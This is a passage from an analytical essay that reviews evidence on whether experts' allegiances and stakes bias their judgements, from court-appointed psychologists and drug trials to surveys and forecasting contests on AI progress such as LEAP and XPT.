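| Defence, court and prosecution | 140 | 3.33 |
| Nobody | 42 | 2.69 |
| Defence only, or defence and court | 18 | 2.04 |
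| Court only | 6 | 3.24 |
| Prosecution only, or prosecution and court | 0 | – |

Opponents of the death penalty were more likely to work only for the defence, and also more likely to refuse every capital case. Because of those refusals, a survey of experts who take capital cases would miss many of the strongest opponents, even if every respondent answered without bias.

Later experiments have had mixed results. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) told 159 psychologists and psychology students, at random, that they had been hired by the defence, the court or the alleged victim's lawyer in a child abuse case. The three groups did not differ significantly in how credible they found the child's statement. But the defence group put more emphasis on evidence against the statement than the group hired by the alleged victim's lawyer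 did.

The stake was small, since participants did the task online for a voucher worth €5 or €7. The sample was also smaller than the 206 participants Otzipka and Volbert planned. Their result suggests that a stake can change which evidence people stress without visibly changing their overall rating.

Allegiance may also affect experts' judgements less when the evidence is clear. Short describes a 2016 experiment in which 25 experts read a police interview with a child. They tended to favour the side that had hired them, especially when the interview was not blatantly flawed.

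A structured scale still leaves some room for judgement, because experts have to explain what the score means, and two who agree on the number may tell a court different things about the risk. Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues (2015), in *Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases*, surveyed 109 evaluators and found that the way they reported Static-99R scores differed with the side they usually worked for. Nobody had assigned these evaluators a side, so selection could account for the difference.

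### Seventy-one teams with the same data

The court experts had to use a fixed scale, but in most research people also choose how to analyse the data, which gives a preference more ways to influence the answer. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, studied this choice using an earlier project in which 158 researchers in 71 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes.

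All the teams received the same survey data. They first reproduced a published study that had found no effect, then extended it as they saw fit. Together they produced 1,253 statistical models, each estimating how support for social programmes changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. The estimates ranged from a fall of about 7 percentage points at the 10th percentile to a rise of about 5 at the 90th.

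Before analysing any data, the researchers had said whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Borjas and Breznau used these answers to class 31 teams as pro-immigration, 31 as moderate and 9 as anti-immigration. After adjusting for the teams' disciplines, skills, experience and size, they found that pro-immigration teams' estimates were 8.5 percentage points higher than anti-immigration teams' (p = 0.008). The gap remained when they also adjusted for whether teams had expected the hypothesis to be true. If the gap is real, it seems to reflect what researchers wanted more than what they expected to find.

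Borjas and Breznau attribute much of it to combinations of five choices:

- whether to merge attitudes to jobs, health and other programmes into one measure
- whether to measure immigration as the foreign-born share of the population or as net arrivals
- whether to use a multilevel model, which allows for differences between countries and years
- whether to include every available country
- whether to include the 2016 survey

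The teams used 58 combinations of these choices. Borjas and Breznau calculated the average result of each combination, then compared the combinations that each camp had picked. The averages differed by 5.8 percentage points between the camps, or 68% of the full gap. This calculation is partly circular, because only anti-immigration teams used the combinations with the lowest averages and only pro-immigration teams used those with the highest. The average for each of those combinations is therefore the camp's own result.

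Four or five other participants also rated each team's method without seeing its results. On a standardised scale, moderate teams averaged 0.35, anti-immigration teams 0.03 and pro-immigration teams −0.33. The lower scores could mean that strong views lead to worse methods, or that reviewers prefer conventional ones. Borjas and Breznau accept that an unconventional method may come closer to the truth.

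The organisers of the original project concluded that researchers' characteristics did not explain the results. Borjas and Breznau reply that the organisers' analysis held modelling choices constant, which hides any effect that researchers' views have through those choices. Comparing only drivers travelling at the same speed would likewise hide crashes that happen because people in a hurry drive faster.

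This reply is sound, but the finding has a more serious problem. Without adjustments, the gap between the two camps was only 3.3 percentage points. Borjas and Breznau acknowledge that it becomes large and significant mainly when they adjust for discipline. They argue the adjustment is necessary because disciplines differ in both methods and politics. According to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, critics answer that Borjas and Breznau never explain why discipline should have hidden the link.

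In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) reproduced the published numbers but found that Borjas and Breznau's coding of disciplines effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams. The adjustment for discipline compares teams within the same category, so a team that is alone in its category contributes nothing to the estimated effect of ideology. These four teams' results went against the hypothesis, and once Auspurg and Brüderl included them, the effect was no longer significant. According to the blog post, it was also not significant in 81 of the 84 models they ran.

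Breznau and Borjas stand by their original conclusions in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026). They also accuse Auspurg and Brüderl of bias, on the grounds that the two have published checks of more than ten studies and found fault with every one. But selection could produce the same record, if they only check studies they already doubt.

The statistician Andrew Gelman pointed out in *The new rule in economics* (2026) that the original paper marks results as significant at p < 0.10, instead of the usual 0.05, and that the reply uses 0.20. The main gap is easily significant at 0.05, so the looser thresholds matter less than the finding's dependence on four teams.

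It is also unclear which answer a supporter of immigration would want. A reader commenting on the blog post points out that some libertarians favour immigration partly because it might reduce support for welfare.

The study is therefore weak evidence that researchers' views changed their results, but much better evidence that those views could have, since competent teams with the same data and question reached opposite answers. Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2022) found that economists' published estimates correlate with their predicted politics, but those economists had chosen their own data and questions.

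Experiments on peer reviewers give clearer evidence about interpretation, because reviewers are randomly assigned what they read. Borjas and Breznau describe a 1975 experiment in which psychologists each read one of two manuscripts about students who had occupied a campus building. The manuscripts differed only in whether they concluded that the activists had higher or lower well-being than other students. Left-leaning psychologists gave better ratings to the version that reported higher well-being. In a 2022 experiment, Norwegian researchers rated the design of an invented study more highly when its conclusion suited left-liberal views.

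Part of the difference may come from reviewers' reasonable distrust of surprising results. But the Norwegian reviewers were rating the design, which was the same in both versions.

### Company-funded drug trials

In drug research, the stake is easy to identify because most trial reports name their funder. The latest Cochrane review on the subject, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), combines 75 papers comparing company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. These papers cover more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (Sismondo, 2021).

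Company-funded studies were more likely to find that the sponsor's product worked, with a *risk ratio* of 1.27 (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). This means that if 50 in 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 in 100 company-funded studies would. The 27 papers added since the review's previous version hardly changed the ratio. That version covered 48 papers and gave 1.24, according to AAFP's *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes*.

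The ratio measures how often results were favourable, but not how much larger the measured benefits were. Nineteen papers examined the size of the benefit, but Lundh and colleagues could not pool them because the papers reported their data in different ways, according to WONCA's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes*, a summary for family doctors.

Company-funded studies also had more favourable overall conclusions, and those conclusions matched the studies' own results less often than in independent studies (risk ratio 0.83, confidence interval 0.70 to 0.98). If the conclusions of 90 in 100 independent studies matched their results, about 75 in 100 company-funded studies would do the same. The risk ratio comes from only six papers, but it is the most direct evidence here on how researchers interpret their results.

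Lundh and colleagues write that standard "risk of bias" assessments cannot explain the difference between company-funded and other studies. These checks mostly concern how a trial was run, for example whether patients were assigned at random and whether those measuring the outcome knew who had received which treatment. A company can meet all these standards and still favour its own drug by testing it against a poor alternative, such as a rival drug given at too low a dose.

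*Negative pressure wound therapy*, a paper on a wound treatment, lists practices that critics associate with company funding, including unsuitable comparisons, selective reporting of the more favourable analyses and restrictions on publication. A reader who has only the published article may have no way to detect an unpublished trial. Lisa Bero, who co-wrote the Cochrane review, told Medical Xpress that no standard tool counted company sponsorship itself as a risk of bias.

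The knowledge explanation is harder to exclude here than in the forensic experiment. A company knows how its drug did in early tests and has little reason to pay for a large trial if the drug did badly. So its trials might succeed more often even if it ran and reported all of them honestly. But this cannot easily explain why conclusions are more favourable than the results support, since a better drug should improve both.

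The same paper on wound treatment cites a comparison of Cochrane reviews with company-supported meta-analyses of the same drugs. The company-supported meta-analyses reached more favourable conclusions. Since the drugs were the same, the difference can't be due to better products, but the reviewers could still choose which trials to include and how to interpret them.

*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of 303 trials funded only by industry and in 80% of 106 trials funded partly by industry, a risk ratio of 1.15. Highly cited trials are an unusual sample, though, because successful treatments may attract more citations.

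### How far the findings apply to AI

Nobody assigns AI researchers to research programmes at random, so no study of them can rule out selection as the forensic experiment does. That experiment applies most directly to people who grade AI systems, for example by scoring how deceptive a model's answers are. An experimenter could repeat it almost unchanged by giving graders the same answers and telling half of them that the developer had hired them and the other half that a critic had.

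This evidence is a poorer guide to the effect of a research bet. The court experts had not chosen their side and had held it for only a few hours or days. Someone who has spent twenty years on a method has more to lose by doubting it, but has also had time to learn what it can do. Public forecasters also risk embarrassment if they are wrong. These differences have opposing effects, so a figure such as 0.85 standard deviations can't be used to correct an AI researcher's forecast.

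Most timeline forecasts resemble the PCL-R more than the Static-99R, because forecasters have no agreed list of facts to count and no fixed weight for each. The evidence is also ambiguous, and the experts who read the police interview were most inclined to favour their own side when the evidence was ambiguous. By this reasoning, a researcher's stake should affect their predicted date for human-level AI more than their count of how many test questions a model got right.

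Even a forecast based on data involves choices like those of the 71 teams. Suppose a forecaster measures the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and expects a major change after six more doublings. If the doubling time is four months in recent data but eight months over a longer period, the change is either two or four years away, depending on which data the forecaster uses. Both choices may be defensible, and a forecaster with a stake in the answer could be influenced by it without noticing. But the dispute over the immigration study is a reason not to assume that this happens. To show it, a researcher would have to find that forecasters' choices follow their bets, and that the pattern doesn't depend on a few people or on one way of coding them.

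The sponsorship findings apply best to companies that publish studies of their own models. Machine learning's version of the poor alternative is a *weak baseline*, a rival method that the researchers have not tuned properly. A reader can also check whether a paper's conclusions go beyond its results without first deciding who is right about AI. This check is rarely possible for a timeline forecast, because forecasters usually choose the date by judgement and there are no separate results to compare it with.

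## AI timeline surveys compared by field and employer

Most surveys of AI experts record each person's field and employer, which are rough substitutes for a research bet, since a survey can't assign one. AI company employees often own shares in the company and hope to build a career there, while economists have less to lose if AI disappoints. If these stakes strongly affect forecasts, company employees should expect faster progress than economists do.

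### Early collections of predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing to* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. They tested the Maes–Garreau law, the suspicion that people date AI just early enough to live to see it. The law implies that predicted dates cluster near the end of each forecaster's expected lifespan, but Armstrong and Sotala found no such pattern. More than a third of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years ahead, and experts' dates were much like non-experts'.

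AI Impacts compared experts who worked on AGI with other AI researchers and found that the AGI group's median date was two decades earlier. If the gap arose because optimists chose to work on AGI, AI researchers as a whole should also give earlier dates than people outside the field. They did, although that comparison included very few people.

AGI researchers may also have had good reasons for their earlier dates. AI Impacts says that expertise could move forecasts in either direction, which weakens its case for treating two decades as an upper limit on the selection effect. The limit holds only if expertise does not make forecasts later. If working on AGI taught people how hard it is and made their dates ten years later, selection would have to account for 30 years to leave a gap of 20.

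### How the wording changes the date

People in that collection made their predictions in their own words, so some of the gap between groups may come from different ideas of what counts as human-level AI. Wording can have a very large effect. In autumn 2023, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues and gave random subsets different versions of the same questions.

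Some researchers estimated when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others answered the same question about every *occupation*, and their combined forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues don't know why they are 69 years apart. One possible reason is that the second group had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and lorry driver, which may have made full automation seem harder.

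The answer format also affected the forecasts. Researchers asked for the year by which the "tasks" milestone had a 50% chance of being reached put it 17 years away. For those asked for probabilities by fixed years, the equivalent figure was 34 years. The formats were randomly assigned, so research bets can't explain the difference.

Forecasts also change quickly. In a similar survey a year earlier, before ChatGPT's release, the combined date for the "tasks" question was 2060, 13 years later than in the newer survey. Comparing groups is therefore informative only if they answered the same question at about the same time.

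Grace and colleagues found one large difference between researchers who answered the same question. Those who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to master all tasks 11 years earlier than the others did. That is more than half the gap that AI Impacts found between AGI researchers and the rest, yet where researchers studied gives them no obvious stake in the forecast.

### Company staff and economists

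For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues put the same questions to several groups between October 2025 and February 2026. Their final sample included 69 economists, 27 employees of companies that build or apply leading AI models, and 25 policy researchers from American think tanks. They also surveyed 401 members of the public and 38 *superforecasters*, generalists with a record of accurate predictions in scored tournaments. The survey took eight hours on average.

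Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030 and estimated the chance that each would best match what happened. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all of the jobs that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses humans at most mental and physical tasks. Respondents also forecast the American economy, both overall and under each scenario.

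The table gives each group's average probability for the rapid scenario and median forecasts of annual economic growth. Karger and colleagues combine the company staff and policy researchers into one group, "AI experts", in most of their analyses.

| Group | Chance of rapid scenario | Growth to 2030 | Growth to 2050 | Growth to 2030 if rapid | Growth to 2050 if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
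| AI experts | 16.1% | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 12.6% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Public | 18.1% | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

*Each growth figure is an annual average over the five years leading up to the date.*

All three expert groups expected growth of 2.5% up to 2030, barely above the recent rate of 2.4%. AI experts rated the rapid scenario only two percentage points more likely than economists did. People within each group disagreed far more. For example, a quarter of AI experts gave the slow scenario a probability of 16.5% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more.

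Combining company staff with policy researchers could hide a difference between them. If the policy researchers gave the rapid scenario 14.0%, as the economists did, company staff must have averaged about 18% to bring the combined figure to 16.1%. If company staff averaged 25%, the policy researchers must have averaged only 6.5%. Working for an AI company could therefore have a moderate effect on forecasts, but a very large effect would require the policy researchers to be unusually sceptical.

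The largest gap in the table is in growth up to 2050 under the rapid scenario, where AI experts expected 5.3% and economists 3.5%. Both groups assumed roughly the same AI, so they mostly disagreed about its effects. Many economists pointed out that electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, which AI experts may not know or may not take seriously enough. Or AI experts may have a better idea of what such a system could do. People who expect AI to transform the economy may also be more likely to work on it.

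AI experts were also more pessimistic than economists about some of the consequences. In the rapid scenario, they expected 8% unemployment in 2050, compared with the economists' 6%, and an income of $95,000 for the typical household, compared with $100,000. People trying to make their industry look good probably wouldn't predict more unemployment and lower incomes. The answers fit better with a sincere belief that AI will be powerful, although a stake in the industry could have contributed to that belief.

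Karger and colleagues also broke down the total variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2030 to find out what the economists disagreed about. About 84% came from uncertainty within individual forecasts, since most economists thought a wide range of growth rates was possible. Another 16% came from disagreement about growth within a given scenario, and only 0.3% from disagreement about how likely the scenarios were. Among the AI experts, these two kinds of disagreement accounted for 14% and 0.5%.

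This suggests that a stake in AI would affect these growth forecasts mainly through beliefs about the economy. But two people can read the same scenario and imagine different AI systems, and the calculation would count some of that difference as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think this effect on the calculation is small, because respondents' written explanations showed a broadly similar understanding of the scenarios.

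There are two reasons to be cautious about the agreement between groups. First, the survey displayed past growth rates prominently, and Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have stayed too close to them, which could have made the groups agree more than they otherwise would have. Second, Karger and colleagues invited up to 2,209 company staff, but only 30 (about 1.4%) completed the survey. Staff willing to spend a working day on a survey for $100 an hour may not be typical of people who build AI.

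### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which employs several of Karger's co-authors, also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey planned to last three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three rounds, in which 339 experts took part: 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 industry employees and 68 economists.

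Murphy and colleagues compared every pair of these groups on each question whose answers could clearly be ranked from slower to faster progress. Of 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, compared with about 20 expected by chance alone. They found no systematic differences, which they say casts doubt on the popular idea that economists are sceptical about AI and company staff are enthusiastic.

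They also warn that small groups make differences harder to detect. Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports one round with 57 industry employees and 60 economists. The average allegiance effect in therapy research, a correlation of 0.262, corresponds to a gap of just over half a standard deviation between two groups of equal size. If industry employees and economists differed by that much on every question, a standard test on groups of this size would detect the difference about four times in five. If they differed by half as much, it would do so about three times in ten.

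LEAP found significant differences in only 7.8% of its comparisons. Working in a particular field or for a company therefore probably does not generally affect forecasts as much as the average allegiance effect in therapy trials, at least among respondents. An effect limited to a few companies is still possible, because only 20 of the 76 industry employees worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

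The people who answered also differed from those invited. Staff of the top AI labs made up 18% of the experts Murphy and colleagues set out to survey but only 8% of respondents, while experts with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of the intended sample and 28% of respondents. The results hardly changed when Murphy and colleagues gave more weight to lab staff and less to experts with ties to effective altruism. However, this doesn't show that the lab staff who declined would have answered like those who took part.

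In February 2026, LEAP asked its members some of the questions from Karger's survey. The median economist gave the rapid scenario 20% in LEAP and 10% in Karger's survey, while AI experts gave it 23% and 15%. The two samples of economists therefore differed more from each other than economists differed from AI experts in either survey. LEAP's computer scientists gave the rapid scenario 15%, less than its economists did. The LEAP survey was later on average, and AI had improved in the meantime, but who happened to take part may matter as much as their profession.

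### Experts and superforecasters

Superforecasters are a useful comparison because they have a record of accuracy and usually no career in AI to protect. On most LEAP questions, their forecasts did not differ significantly from the experts'. The superforecasters expected less progress in 26% of forecasts and more in 4%. For example, the median expert thought that driverless vehicles would provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median superforecaster thought 8%. But superforecasters expected drugs discovered by AI to earn 45% of sales from recently approved drugs in 2040, while experts expected 25%.

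Superforecasters on the whole gave lower forecasts than experts, as we would expect if experts' stakes made them overestimate AI. But the gap may also exist because experts know more about AI. One way to distinguish these explanations is to see which group changes its mind as new evidence comes in. LEAP asked its members in summer 2025, and again in April and May 2026, how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9.

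| Group | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

These figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) and cover only people who answered both times. The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17 because superforecasters moved further. This fits the knowledge explanation, in which outsiders come to agree with insiders once they have seen more of the evidence. But superforecasters may also have been partly deferring to the experts, or both groups may have been too impressed by recent progress.

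In the same round, members forecast when AGI would arrive. LEAP defined AGI as a system on sale that can outperform a very good professional on at least 90% of the economically useful desk-based tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much as the professional.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panel members would agree that AGI existed. If AGI arrived by then, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

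These dates leave out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. An overall chance of 50% is 62.5% of the remaining 80%, which the experts reach around 2057, halfway between 2050 and 2065. Experts and superforecasters both expect AGI much later than the heads of the leading AI companies do. Superforecasters gave a slightly earlier date than experts, the opposite of what we would expect if experts' careers made them overoptimistic.

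### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

LEAP's first round used the same three scenarios as Karger and colleagues, and critics objected to how its results were reported. Members had predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. The first version of the paper reported the average answer for the rapid scenario as a "23% chance" that it would happen.

A predicted share of votes is not a probability. A member who is almost certain that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid" and one for whom 30% is only a best guess would both answer 30%. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's launch post for the panel, the blogger titotal explained the error in full and the institute corrected the wording.

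Critics also complained that even the slow scenario included a lot of progress, and that researchers who expected much less still had to choose it. The first version of the paper described it as a plateau close to current abilities, although the scenario included robots that could unload a dishwasher in some homes. However, LEAP had told members to pick the best match, not to endorse every detail.

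Predicting what a panel will say could also hide the effect of research bets. A researcher who thinks language models are a dead end may still expect most of the panel to be impressed by them in 2030. Members who disagree about AI could give similar answers because they are all predicting the same vote. LEAP's AGI question has the same weakness, since it depends on when most panel members will agree that AGI exists.

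### A forecast that came true early

Most of LEAP's forecasts can't be scored yet, but one of its boldest can. In August and September 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous problems in mathematics, only one of which had been solved at the time.

In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the computer-checked proof in 88 hours. In November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November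 2026) reports that Alpöge found it with Anthropic's AI, Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain software for checking proofs, certified the proof as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

The *Brier score*, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

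| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 81% (a quarter of experts gave more) | 0.04 |
| 60% (median expert) | 0.16 |
| 50% (a coin toss) | 0.25 |
| 30% (a quarter of experts gave less) | 0.49 |

The median expert's forecast scored better than a coin toss, but the score ignores how early the event came. A constant yearly chance that added up to 60% by the end of 2040 would have reached only about 7% by late November 2026. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 were further off, giving AI a 50% chance of solving a problem of this kind within 27 years, by about 2050.

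Some of the reasons that LEAP's members gave involved a judgement about someone else's stake. Many experts with high forecasts cited Demis Hassabis, whose company was working with mathematicians on one of the problems. He said in January 2025 that they were close to solving it and might need a year or a year and a half. Few of those with low forecasts mentioned his claim, and some who did dismissed it as a company talking up its work. One instead quoted the president of the institute that awards the prizes, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious.

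Hassabis had an obvious stake in his claim, but he was much closer to the truth. Another company published first, slightly later than he had suggested. The experts who discounted his claim because of his stake may have ignored useful inside knowledge. One case doesn't show that company claims are generally reliable, since people remember the ones that come true.

A shorter-term forecast suggests that people without a stake in AI can underestimate it too. In April and May 2026, LEAP's members predicted the longest programming task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert takes. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. A model from Anthropic reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

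### Opinions about danger

AI researchers' safety judgements do not simply favour their profession either. Their careers may lead them to play down the danger, but many still report a substantial risk. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 68.3% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Between 37.8% and 51.4% of all respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome that bad.

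In LEAP, 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public. The experts were less positive than the superforecasters, who have less at stake. But LEAP's experts include many policy researchers, some of whom may have entered the field because they were worried, so the gap doesn't show that working on AI makes people pessimistic.

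The clearest difference between groups in these surveys is in Field's small survey, where industry staff were much more likely than safety researchers to call catastrophic risks overstated. But people usually choose to work on safety because of what they believe about AI's dangers, whereas economists and computer scientists seldom choose their field because of when they believe AI will arrive. We would therefore expect safety researchers and industry staff to differ more than economists and computer scientists do, even if nobody's judgement were distorted.

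### Fields and employers are not research bets

None of these comparisons groups people by the research approach they have bet on. LEAP would put a language-model engineer at OpenAI in the same industry category as an engineer at a company building world models, although their bets are opposed.

Comparing forecasts by employer could hide even a very strong effect of research bets. Suppose that in both industry and universities, half of the researchers work on language models and expect AGI in 2035, while the other half work on rival methods and expect it in 2065. The average forecast would be 2050 in both industry and universities, despite the 30-year gap between researchers working on different methods.

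Grouping all experts together may also have hidden a difference in the early collections of predictions, where experts' forecasts resembled everyone else's until AI Impacts separated out the AGI researchers. Working on AGI when few others did was a bet that AGI was achievable, so this comparison probably comes closest to comparing people by their research bets. It also has the largest gap in predicted dates between professional groups, although it rests on a few dozen public statements.

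Grace and colleagues asked their respondents which area of AI they had worked in longest. That is closer to a research bet than an employer is, but two people who work on language may disagree about whether larger language models will lead to AGI. To show whether forecasts differ by research bet, a survey would need questions about which approach each person works on and for how long. It would also need a question about what they believed when they chose that approach, to separate bias from selection.

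## Forecasting contests and who was right about AI progress

When experts' and outsiders' forecasts differ, only the outcomes can show which group is wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute held a contest in 2022, before it set up LEAP, and by mid-2025 it could score some of the forecasts.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants, about half superforecasters and half experts. They answered 172 questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, with deadlines ranging from 2024 to 2100. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process in which participants first made their own forecasts and then debated them in teams, mostly through written comments.

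The organisers could not reward anyone in 2022 for being right about 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) explains that they instead offered bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive arguments and accurately predicted the other participants' forecasts. They wanted to find out whether people with these two skills also make reliable long-range forecasts.

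The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Superforecasters put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and experts put it at roughly 3% to 4%.

Four months of debate changed few minds, even though participants were offered money for persuading others. Some participants blamed the format. One recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time the original reasoning had faded from memory. Another thought that strong team identities had made people stubborn.

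The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 51% of them dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Experts willing to spend months discussing existential risk may already have been more worried about it than their colleagues. The gap between the groups is therefore weak evidence of what AI experts in general believe.

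Participants who gave high risk estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. We would expect a career in AI to inflate only someone's estimate for AI. A general tendency to expect disaster fits the pattern better, although people who work on existential risk as a whole have a stake in all three dangers.

### How the short-term forecasts turned out

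In *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 questions with known outcomes. Three were about AI's results on the standard tests MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). A fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcomes.

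| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts and the superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters, who had less at stake, were further off on all four questions. On each question, the experts gave the actual outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The same rapid improvement in language models lay behind all four results, so they are closer to a single event than to four independent ones, and multiplying the ratios together, which gives about 65, would overstate the experts' advantage.

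The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and experts 600,000.

In both fields, the experts expected more technological progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. This makes it less convincing that experts did better on AI because they understood the subject, since expertise should have helped on green technology too. A general optimism about new technology would explain both results, though two climate questions and four related AI questions are limited evidence.

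The groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The most and least accurate were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance from the 50th to the 57th percentile, and the difference was not statistically significant. Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public.

However, individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to predict that current trends would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute says the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about things that change slowly. A forecaster who always expects little change can therefore earn a good overall score and still be badly wrong about the one technology that is changing quickly.

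Someone who ignored the AI experts in 2022 because of their stake in the field, and asked the superforecasters instead, would have been even less prepared for the next three years of AI progress. But the results don't justify simply trusting the experts, who gave the actual outcomes an average probability of only about a quarter. Combining forecasts helped much more than choosing between the groups would have. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, an improvement more than five times the gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups.

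The institute sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 short-term questions and compared their views on risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and those views were all close to zero. The test was weak because many of the questions had nothing to do with AI, and participants' overall scores may have been too similar to separate the skilled from the lucky. Even so, neither the worried participants nor the calm ones can cite their accuracy in this contest as evidence for their estimates of extinction risk by 2100.

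More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### The AI Digest survey

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest recruited 421 people, mainly through its newsletter and the social network X, to forecast AI progress by the end of that year. The research group Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* describes a surge in AI's abilities once it can automate AI research.

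About 73% of the forecasters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, though usually no more than five years. Most already expected dramatic change. Half thought that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. If such beliefs lead people to exaggerate AI progress, this group's forecasts should have been too high.

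| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research problems (human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
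| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

*Starting values include OpenAI's o3 model where its results were available.*

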